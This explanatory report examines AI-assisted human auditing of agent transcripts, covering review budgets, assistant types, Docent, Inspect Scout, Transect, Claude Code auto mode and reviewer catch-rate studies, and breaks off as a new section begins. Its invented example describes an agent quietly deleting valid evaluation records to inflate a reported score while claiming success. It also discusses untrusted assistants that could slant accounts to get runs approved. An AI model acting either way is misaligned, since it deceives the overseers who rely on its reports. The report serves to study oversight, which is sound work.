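# AI-assisted human auditing of AI agents: how much review time it saves, and whether it lets an untrusted model shape the verdict

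## What a human audit of agent activity involves, and what AI tools take over

In AI-assisted auditing of AI agents, an AI model prepares the record of an agent's work for a person, who decides whether the work was acceptable. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. It runs in a loop. Its model writes a message, which usually contains a tool call (a command for a piece of software). The software executes the command and returns the output to the model, which writes its next message. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent partly by its ability to determine independently how to accomplish its task. One request from a user can therefore lead to hundreds of actions that the user didn't individually ask for.

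The transcript of such a run records the instruction, the model's messages, its tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model wrote down. The reviewer is the person who decides whether the run, or a single action in it, is acceptable.

Agent transcripts are long. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran security exercises on models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Most of the transcripts contained between 100 and 800 messages, and many ran to more than 10,000 words. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single research run of almost 13 million tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word). Agents to which the first agent had delegated work produced 89 per cent of those tokens.

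Reviewers' hours do not grow at that rate. The audit budget is the fixed number of reviewer hours available for a period or a body of agent activity. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review 200 runs of 10,000 words each. That allows 12 minutes per run, but reading one run at 250 words a minute takes 40 minutes. The team can read 60 runs in full and leave the other 140 unread, or it can have a model do part of the reading.

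### One run, and two moments at which to check it

In an invented example, a researcher keeps the code and data for a small study in a repository. The study tests a language model on an evaluation set of 400 records, and a table in the repository reports that the model gets 312 of them right (78.0 per cent). The researcher asks an agent to tidy the repository and get the automatic tests to pass, and adds that the reported results must not change.

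The agent takes 180 steps. Most are routine, such as deleting unused files and correcting the documentation. At step 109 it finds that one test fails because 40 of the records produce errors. Six of the 40 are malformed and lack a reference answer. The other 34 are sound, but the model under study replies to them in the wrong format, which the study's rules count as a wrong answer. At step 112 the agent runs a script, clean_eval.py, that drops all 40 records, and the test passes. At step 114 it saves the change with the note "remove malformed records", and at step 171 it regenerates the results table, which now shows 312 right out of 360, or 86.7 per cent. Its closing message lists the tidying and reports that all tests pass.

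In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce used model-based judges to check 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents for overselling success, which includes declaring unfinished work done and concealing errors. The judges found severe cases in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 transcripts from a public collection and in 0.1 per cent of 3,627 from Transluce's own staff. These rates are rough because they rely on models' judgements.

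A person could check the invented run at either of two moments. The first is before step 112 takes effect, when the agent proposes to run clean_eval.py and waits for approval. A permission prompt shows the command and perhaps a line of description. The reviewer can still prevent the deletion but has little information, because the prompt shows the name of a script and the inflated table won't appear for another 59 steps. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a test of this setting in which 1,053 paid participants each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts.

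The other moment comes after step 180, when the reviewer audits the finished run. The reviewer can then read the whole record in any order and compare the table from step 171 with the old one. But the deletion has already happened, so the reviewer can only reverse it and warn anyone who has used the new figure. Audits of this kind may also cover many runs at once. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations for cases in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' real systems. The evaluation group METR and the lab Redwood Research had over 70,000 agent messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts to review, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

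### Four jobs in one review

Auditing the finished run looks like one activity, reading, but it contains four jobs.

The reviewer first has to find the relevant steps. In the example these are steps 109, 112, 114 and 171 out of 180, and nothing marks them. The reviewer then has to read them, which means opening the script and looking at the 40 records as well as the agent's messages about them. Finally, the reviewer has to work out what the steps mean together. Step 112 looks like a clean-up script and step 171 like a routine update, so the reviewer has to connect them to see that the score rose by 8.7 points while the model under study stayed the same. Pilditch and colleagues describe this work when they write that long transcripts require scarce subject expertise and connecting events that lie far apart.

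Finally, the reviewer judges the result against what was allowed. The instruction forbade any change in the reported results, so dropping the 34 sound records breaks it. Removing the six malformed ones might count as tidying, but it also changes the figure, to 79.2 per cent. To decide whether that was allowed, the reviewer needs to know the rules of the study, which may not appear in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues therefore have reviewers establish the task, the scoring, the tools and the prompts before drawing conclusions from the log.

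People had ways to save time on these jobs before models could help. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full, reading only the beginning and end of others, and reading perhaps five turns on either side of a moment of interest. In the invented run, someone who read only the first and last 20 steps would see the new table but miss the reason for it.

### What the assistant puts in front of the reviewer

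The assistant is the model or program that prepares material for the reviewer, and it may be the same model that acted. Whatever it presents to the reviewer about the run is called its account. Assistants differ in which of the four jobs they take over. For each kind of assistant, the table shows what might appear on the reviewer's screen after the 180-step run.

| Kind of assistance | Job it takes over | What the reviewer sees |
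|---|---|---|
| Search and clustering | Finding | Results for "changes to data files": steps 41, 112, 158. Groups: file clean-up (96 steps), documentation (41), test repair (31), results (12) |
| Highlights | Finding | The full transcript, with steps 112 and 139 in yellow |
| Summary | Reading | "The agent removed unused files, standardised names, cleaned the evaluation data and repaired the failing tests." |
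| Explanation | Working out what the steps add up to | "The agent dropped 40 records because they were malformed and made a test fail." |
| Fault-finding critique | Working out what the steps add up to, for faults only | "Step 112 drops 40 records, but only 6 lack a reference answer. The reported score rises as a result." |
| Evidence assembly | Finding, and gathering what to read | The text of clean_eval.py, the 40 dropped records, and the results table before and after, each with its step number |
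| Recommended verdict | Judging | "Acceptable. Confidence 8 out of 10." |

A search misses anything its query doesn't match. Dubois and colleagues searched agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which a model had refused its task. They found a few cases, then discovered by reading that models refuse in many other words. Similarly, a search for "delete" would miss step 112 if the script keeps the passing records and never mentions deleting the rest. Anthropic had the same problem at a larger scale when the AI agent searching transcripts for its scan missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the set, which included a fourth incident from January 2026, in August while assembling material for METR. Clustering failures are harder to notice, because step 112 does appear in the list, but under test repair with 30 other steps that don't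 need attention.

With highlights, the reviewer still has the complete text but has no reason to look at the 178 unhighlighted steps. If the assistant had highlighted step 139 but not step 112, the page would have looked just as complete.

The summary in the table contains no false statements. The agent did clean the evaluation data, in a sense, and six of the records needed it. But the summary omits how many records were affected (40), that 34 of them were sound, and that the score changed. The explanation is worse, because the reason it gives applies to only six records. Its word "malformed" is also suspect, because it comes from the agent's own note at step 114. An assistant that takes its reasons from the agent's notes gives the reviewer the agent's version of events as if it were an independent account.

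A critique omits what went well, and usually the context that might excuse a fault. The one in the table happens to identify the real problem. It could as easily have pointed out that step 87 renames a file without correcting the documentation, which would be true but irrelevant. A critique can also allege a fault that does not exist. In evidence assembly, the assistant makes no claims. It gives the reviewer the script, the records and the two tables, and the reviewer must see unaided that the score rose for a bad reason. The assistant can still omit evidence. If it had left out the older table, nothing on the screen would show that the figure had changed.

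Real systems generally attach some supporting information to a recommended verdict, though a verdict can be given alone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives each transcript to several reviewer models, together with information about the intended solution. Each model returns a score, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. For its published results on cheating, CAISI averaged the confidence values and reported detections at 5 or above. People then validated every instance of successful cheating in the report, but NIST, which houses CAISI, cautions that some cases may have been missed. The message numbers help a person check a transcript flagged for cheating, but there is no comparable starting point for checking one that the models cleared.

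### Docent

Working tools combine several of these kinds. Transluce published the first version of Docent on 24 March 2025. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a faster way for people who build and test agents to find corrupted tasks, faults in the surrounding software and unexpected behaviour. Transluce says its core functions are summarising, clustering and searching transcripts. In an early example, Docent showed that agents on InterCode, a benchmark evaluators often use to assess cyber risk, were calling software packages missing from their environment. Transluce reports that the success rate of OpenAI's model GPT-4o rose from 68.6 to 78 per cent once the packages were installed, so the lower score was partly due to the faulty set-up.

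In June 2026 Transluce added analysis plans to Docent. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that users had begun to hand the analysis itself to coding agents, which can parse data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions or pick convenient examples, and that these errors don't show in the finished report. An analysis plan breaks the work into visible steps. A query step selects data by fixed rules, and a reading step gives each selected item to a language model with a written question. To look for cheating on SWE-rebench, a software engineering benchmark, Transluce used a plan in which GPT-5.5 checked each of 200 successful runs against a definition of suspicious conduct.

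The person's part is to inspect the method, including which runs are examined, what question is asked and what definition is used. The person can open any step and its results, but the design does not require anyone to read the 200 transcripts, or even to inspect the method. Transluce's documentation page *Analysis Plans* explains that the user's settings determine whether reading steps wait for a person's approval before they run. An explicit instruction in the script, which the coding agent writes, overrides those settings in either direction.

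Users can also ask a question in plain language and receive a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's *Docent Agent* notes that each step of an analysis can cite only the items passed directly into it. If the tool examines 100 transcripts one at a time and then groups the 100 results in a single further step, a claim about a group can cite only those results, which are themselves a model's descriptions. The reviewer has to trace the claim back through the analysis plan to get from "some agents altered evaluation data" to the script at step 112.

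### The UK AI Security Institute's transcript analysis

AISI's study of 6,390 test transcripts, published in October 2025, divided the work between people and machines differently. Nine models each attempted 71 security exercises ten times. In each exercise, the agent had to find and submit a hidden string of text called a flag. AISI usually reports the share of tasks that a model solves, but *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that this share can mislead because it does not show why an agent failed, and because agents with similar scores may differ in how often they misreport progress or take disruptive actions.

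People started by reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noting what looked odd. Their notes determined what to count. Ordinary programs then counted the messages of each type in all 6,390 transcripts, measured the length of the commentary and recorded which tools the agent called. AISI also ran keyword searches and a language model scan on a subset. In the scan, GPT-4.1 checked one message at a time for a given statement, for instance that the available information was not enough to solve the task. Staff spot-checked positive and negative results, though AISI says statistical validation would have been better. Scanning ten failed runs from each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement.

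In one case, the readers found a behaviour and the programs then measured its extent. The readers saw one model, anonymised as B4, refuse tasks by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting flags. The programs' counts showed that about 30 per cent of B4's transcripts were some 800 messages long, far longer than they should have been, and that 95 per cent of B4's messages in those transcripts were variants of the same apology.

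This scan would probably not have flagged the invented run. The scanner received the agents' commentary but not their tool calls or hidden reasoning, a limit that AISI acknowledges, and the deletion at step 112 happens inside a script. AISI also found that scanning message by message gave more reliable results than scanning entire transcripts. But scanning that way would never give the model steps 112 and 171 together, so the person would still have to connect them, and may have no reason to open that transcript.

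AISI has since replaced the improvised scans with Inspect Scout, software it built with the company Meridian Labs and released in early 2026. Users write reusable scanners for refusals, command errors or anything else they want to detect. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* leaves two tasks to people: reading at least a few transcripts before designing a scanner, and checking a subset of the scanner's results for accuracy afterwards. If the question is subjective, such as whether an output was harmful, the check may need several annotators.

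Transect, which AISI announced in October 2026, builds on Scout and is for people reading a single very long run. It places recorded facts and model-written labels on one timeline. The program extracts the facts, such as token use and messages from a human operator, without a model. For the labels, language models divide the run into phases and write a headline and a short summary for each. The labels link to the transcript turns they cover, so the report is source-linked, at least at the level of the phase. Pilditch and colleagues contrast Docent's interactive exploration with Transect's use of one fixed set of definitions for every run of the same evaluation.

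According to the package's technical appendix, the labelling model by default receives excerpts of up to 300 characters from each message and piece of reasoning, along with the names of the tools but not the commands themselves. For step 112, that might amount to a remark about fixing a test and the word "bash". Transect labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Users can raise the character limit or write a scanner that also receives the commands, as Pilditch and colleagues did for their own case study, but a default report on the invented run could well show a card headed "Repaired failing tests". The card would link to the script, but the reviewer would need some reason to follow the link.

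### Trusted and untrusted models

The omissions described so far are accidental, caused by a length limit or a badly chosen query. Pilditch and colleagues warn that even without deliberate omissions, model-assisted analysis risks "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". The assistant might also leave something out on purpose.

A model is untrusted if it is capable enough to mislead people on purpose and nobody has shown that it will not. It may still be entirely honest. A model is trusted if its users have good reason to believe it will not mislead them on purpose, often because it is too weak to do so successfully. A trusted model can still be inaccurate, and a weak model may well make more mistakes than a strong one, which is much of the reason it is hard to choose an assistant.

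A trusted assistant might write "cleaned the evaluation data" in the summary above because it misunderstood the script. An untrusted assistant might make the same mistake, or it might understand the script and choose the phrase to get the run approved. The reviewer cannot tell from the phrase alone which of these happened.

Developers often have practical reasons to use a strong model as the assistant, and sometimes it is the same model that acted. In the Transect case study, Claude Opus 4.7 both did the research and labelled the transcript. Nothing in the study suggests that the labels were slanted, but if a model did tend to hide a certain kind of action, a second copy might too. Pilditch and colleagues asked the model five times to see how stable the labels were, but repeating the question would not reveal a tendency that both copies shared.

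The team with 40 hours and 200 runs needs to know how many more runs it can review with AI assistance, and how many bad ones it then catches. It also needs to know whether a reviewer who relies on a model's account of a run still provides a check on models, or has begun to approve whatever the account makes look acceptable.

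## What reviewers catch without help

An assistant is worth using only if reviewers do better with it than without it, so the comparison has to start with reviewers working alone. Two rates describe their accuracy. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items they reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of acceptable items they reject.

Neither rate means much without the other. Suppose 10 of the team's 200 runs are bad. A reviewer who rejects all 200 has a perfect catch rate but hasn't separated the bad runs from the good ones. A reviewer who rejects 8 of the bad runs and 19 of the 190 good ones has a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false rejection rate of 10 per cent, and somebody then has to sort through 27 rejected runs to find the 19 good ones.

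### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The test with 1,053 paid participants comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode is an automated check that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic ran the test while deciding whether to make auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code.

A research vendor hired professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

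The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining cells of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
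| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught little that auto mode missed. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it let through, and requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

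In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate can't show whether they do, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that many commands deserved it. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But users can reject a plan because they would have designed the software differently, while few have preferences about routine commands such as listing a directory, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how often they catch problems. Sixty-two per cent of users have either switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

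The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose and little sense of which commands were normal there. Each saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the 13.6 per cent whether one tester in seven was vigilant throughout or every tester had a one-in-seven chance of noticing. The difference would matter to a team choosing its reviewers. Anthropic also doesn't report the testers' false rejection rate, which is how often they refused harmless commands.

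The experiment's most important limit for auditing is its setting, since permission prompts interrupt people who are trying to do something else. It didn't measure what someone would catch while auditing a finished run, when they have no other task.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

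These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or their caution. The ranking could also reverse if the safety systems flagged the two modes at different rates, which Anthropic doesn't publish. For example, at hypothetical rates of 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions.

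### How much an approval is worth

Organisations that keep a person in the loop often want to be able to say that someone approved each action. The value of that approval as evidence depends on a ratio:

approval ratio = P(approve | safe) / P(approve | dangerous)

The likelihood ratio of an approval is the probability that the reviewer approves an action if it is safe, divided by the probability that they approve it if it is dangerous. Multiplying the prior odds that an action is safe by this ratio gives the odds after an approval. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the approval is no evidence that the action is safe.

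Anthropic's testers approved 86.4 per cent of dangerous commands. If nearly all commands in everyday use are safe, the 97 per cent approval rate there is close to the rate for safe commands. Approval then multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97 / 0.864 = 1.12. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, those odds rise from 99 to 1 before review to about 111 to 1 after approval. The share of dangerous commands falls from 1 per cent before review to 0.9 per cent among those approved.

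This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different populations, users at work and testers in a study. But even if people approved every safe command, the ratio would only reach 1 / 0.864, or 1.16, so improving it substantially would require a higher catch rate.

In one arm of the study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day and decided whether to approve each of its 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, for instance by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The participants approved 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions and 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones, a ratio of 2.3. At these rates, if 1 action in 100 were bad, about 0.4 per cent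 of the approved actions would be bad.

That is much better than 1.12, possibly because Yan's participants had several advantages that people lack when they work with a coding agent all day. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only eighteen prompts, so participants had little time to get bored, and seven were for bad actions, which frequently reminded them that the agent could overstep.

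The results also varied widely between actions. Only 4 of the 34 participants stopped the agent from telephoning the airport to confirm a flight, but 27 stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have wanted the agent to make the call. "Overreach" is a looser category than "dangerous", and a catch rate depends on what the reviewer is supposed to catch.

### Why people approve

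The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people who have to keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering article from Anthropic, gives this as a reason for building the automated check.

Many developers say they skim an agent's permission requests or approve them by default. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. In the survey, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee who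 does read the requests called it exhausting.

In the same survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, reviewers should catch a larger share of the commands that look destructive than of those that don't. But most testers in Anthropic's study approved planted commands that were clearly dangerous. The two studies had different participants, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be cautious about the self-reports.

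Fatigue can explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment, but it doesn't explain well why the rate started at only 17 per cent. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. They may have brought the habit from other work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered.

Real prompts also often contain too little information for a good decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common kind of prompt in deployed products, a raw command on a single line, is also the least informative. The conventional prompt built as the baseline for *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) leaves out the command's arguments, the applicable policy and the history of the run.

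*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user let the agent act without permission prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with a few cases involving both. One prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Step 112 of the invented run has the same form. More breaks would help with reviewer fatigue, but they would not make a prompt like this more informative.

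### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

One could conclude from these results that people shouldn't approve individual actions at all, and Anthropic largely acts on that conclusion. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

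Auto mode relies on a classifier, a model that decides which of the agent's actions may proceed. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first has flagged. According to Anthropic's engineering article, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own prose, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

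In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the full system blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Combining this with the 11 per cent of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed in the later experiment gives an approval ratio of about 9. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the earlier version missed 17 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 6. These ratios also mix datasets and versions, but both are far above 1.12.

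In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

Yan tested a setup in which a model passes doubtful cases to a person, using another 44 participants. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. The participants approved those seven 46.1 per cent of the time. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the decisions go back to the user in the sessions that have gone worst.

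Letting people set rules in advance did no better. Yan's third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that was asked to approve every action.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic commissioned outside firms for parts of its testing, and in one of their evaluations all 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through planted instructions failed. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a software package's ordinary-looking installation instructions if these fetch a second, malicious package. The survey *How Agents Ask for Permission*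 (2026) objects that in commercial products a model reviewer is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over it. Claude Code users can adjust what the classifier trusts and blocks, but they can't rewrite its fixed instructions.

Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode replaces careful review, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In the engineering article, it concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment neither supports nor refutes this, because it measured people clicking through prompts in the middle of other work and didn't measure people who check carefully.

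The check is also narrower than an audit. Anthropic aims it at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. At step 112 of the invented run, the classifier would receive the researcher's instruction that the results must not change, and the script too if the agent had written it during the session. But it wouldn't receive the 40 records or the output of the failing test, and it isn't mainly aimed at changes the researcher can undo from the repository's history. It might well let the script run. Direct edits to files inside the project skip the classifier on the grounds that the user can review them later, so auto mode still leaves the audit of the finished run to be done.

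### When careful reviewers read the same run

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how long careful reading takes. It contains 1,140 failed agent runs, averaging 156 steps, for testing methods of diagnosis. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science studied the task, history and result of each run, and marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. Many runs involved several agents with different jobs, so the students also named the role responsible. Annotating a run typically took 30 to 40 minutes. At that speed, the team with 40 hours could get through 60 to 80 of its 200 runs.

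For the 294 runs that more than one student annotated, Zhang and colleagues compared the annotations in pairs, 310 in all. The two students chose the same step in 40.3 per cent of the pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1 per cent. They named the same role in 66.1 per cent. In an earlier calibration round on 100 other runs, only 24.7 per cent of pairs agreed on the step.

The rate at which students agree limits how accurate they can be on average. If each run has one correct answer, at most one of two students who disagree can be right. Even if both students were right in the 40.3 per cent of pairs that agreed, and one was right in every other pair, average accuracy would be only 0.403 + 0.597 / 2, or about 70 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, since two students can agree on a wrong step.

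Some of the disagreement may arise because the question allows more than one reasonable answer. In the invented run, one reader could call the script at step 112 the decisive error, while another could choose the decision at step 109 to treat 40 failing records as a cleaning problem. Such near misses explain only a minority of the differences, since 16.8 per cent of the pairs that disagreed on the step were within five steps of each other. When two students blamed different roles, the steps they chose were a median of 42 apart, so they had probably explained the failure differently.

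These readers had two advantages over an ordinary auditor. They knew that every run had failed, so they never had to decide whether anything was wrong. They also had model-written summaries of the agent's activity, so the study isn't a strictly unassisted baseline. The researchers had told the model not to judge causes. Without the summaries, the readers might have taken longer or agreed less, though a shared summary could also have led two readers to the same mistake.

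Automated diagnosis was too inaccurate to replace human review. Zhang and colleagues' method found the final reference step in 24.1 per cent of all runs. On a subset of 200 runs, it reached 31.5 per cent with the best of five models.

In an audit, it matters more that reviewers agree on whether to accept the run than on exactly which step went wrong. Two reviewers could reject the invented run for different reasons, and both reviews would be useful. But a developer who wants to fix the agent needs to know the cause, and a second reviewer will often name a different one.

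### How developers review finished work

Few developers can spend 40 minutes on every run. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers generally gave agents small tasks, so their habits may not carry over to runs of several hours.

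Developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the output afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent work. Much of their effort went into the plan, which is consistent with Claude Code's users rejecting 39 per cent of plans. But Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers then treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. Even a developer who has argued over a plan at length may therefore not notice that the agent departed from it.

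The interviewed developers took three other shortcuts. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the output and the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to spot its mistakes. One developer reviewed every line of a feature, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped it, despite not having known the programming language a month earlier.

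Developers reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another was happy to let an agent work unchecked on a prototype. Reviewing also got harder with each correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others, and the developer then had to read everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. Interviews can't show how many faults reviewers miss as a result, but reviewers would probably miss the deletion in the invented run, because the plan would have listed passing tests and the tests do pass.

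## How far faster review stretches a fixed budget

A team that can't read every run can review a random sample. How many bad runs it finds depends on the hours available (H), the hours one review takes (t), the share of runs that are bad (p) and the catch rate (s):

catches = (H / t) × p × s

With H hours available and t hours per review, the team reviews H / t runs. A share p of runs is bad, and the reviewer rejects a share s of the bad ones. If the team has 100 hours and each review takes 20 minutes, it reviews 300 runs. If 5 per cent of runs are bad and the reviewer rejects 60 per cent of those, the sample contains 15 bad runs on average, and the reviewer rejects 9 of them.

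An assistant shortens t and may also change s. Dividing the catches with assistance by the catches without it gives

gain = (old t / new t) × (new s / old s)

The first factor is the speed-up. H and p cancel, so a team can judge an assistant from review times and catch rates alone, without knowing what share of its runs are bad, which teams rarely know.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that AI assistance cut law students' time per review by 25.9 per cent. With the same saving, a review here would take 14.8 minutes and the team would get through about 405 transcripts, a speed-up of 1 / (1 − 0.259), or 1.35 times. If the catch rate stayed at 60 per cent, the team would catch 12 bad transcripts instead of 9.

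That gain disappears if the catch rate falls to 60 / 1.35, or about 44 per cent. The reviewer then catches 9 bad transcripts, as before, but the larger sample contains 20, so 11 pass review instead of 6. If people treat a reviewer's approval as evidence that a run is safe, the team is then worse off than it was without the assistant.

Rejections also take time, because somebody has to look into each one. If the reviewer also rejects 10 per cent of the acceptable transcripts, about one transcript in eight ends in a rejection. At 40 minutes each, rejections add 5 minutes to the average review, with or without the assistant. The speed-up drops from 1.35 to 25 / 19.8, or 1.26.

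### When every item needs approval

Faster review increases coverage only if some items would otherwise go unreviewed. When a person must approve every item, as with permission prompts, the number of items is fixed at N and the expected number of catches is N × p × s, so faster review can increase catches only by raising s.

If the team with 40 hours and 200 runs, 10 of them bad, must have a person approve every run, it has 12 minutes for each. With a speed-up of 1.35, the reviewer can do about 16 minutes' worth of unassisted work in that time and may catch more bad runs. The reviewer could also check each run as thoroughly as before, catch the same number, and finish in just under 30 hours. But if the catch rate falls from 60 to 44 per cent, the team catches 4.4 bad runs instead of 6, and it can't make up the loss by reviewing more runs because it already reviews them all.

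So the same assistant can be worth using for a sampled audit but harmful at an approval gate. A team that samples can tolerate some decline in the catch rate, up to the break-even point, whereas any decline at a gate means more bad runs get through.

### Why the speed-up has a ceiling

An assistant usually accelerates only part of a review. If it makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the new time is (1 − f) + f/k of the old time, so

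speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs that can run only partly in parallel. Suppose reading takes 10 minutes of a 20-minute review, and interpreting and judging the steps takes the other 10. An assistant that makes reading twice as fast cuts the review to 15 minutes, a speed-up of 1.33. One that makes reading ten times as fast cuts it to 11 minutes, a speed-up of 1.82. Even if reading took no time, the speed-up would be only 2. For a speed-up of 5, the assistant would have to take over at least 80 per cent of the work, including much of the reviewer's thinking.

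The reviewer also has to check the assistant. If checking takes a share c of the original review time, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k + c)

In the example where reading is ten times as fast, 4 minutes of checking reduce the speed-up from 1.82 to 1.33, and 9 minutes eliminate it. Checking can easily take that long. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants verifying an agent's work had access to a browser, and many redid the task themselves.

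AI assistance saves little reading when the reviewer still checks everything. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps. The team considered purely manual labelling too expensive, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels for each run and cite its evidence. But because strong models often misjudge code, two people then reviewed each complete run, checked the evidence and settled every label. The draft may have saved them much of the work of forming and writing down a diagnosis, but they still had to read the whole run.

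Zhao and colleagues' reviewers agreed well on the failed runs, with Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The students in Zhang and colleagues' study chose the same decisive step in only 40 per cent of pairs. Zhao and colleagues' runs were much shorter, at about 35 steps on average, which probably made agreement easier. Starting from the same draft may also have made the reviewers agree more.

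### A trial on court cases

Worledge and colleagues ran a trial on default judgments to test whether reviewers can be faster without becoming less accurate. A court can grant a default judgment when the person being sued never responds. Nobody argues the other side, so the court's own review is an important protection against bad claims.

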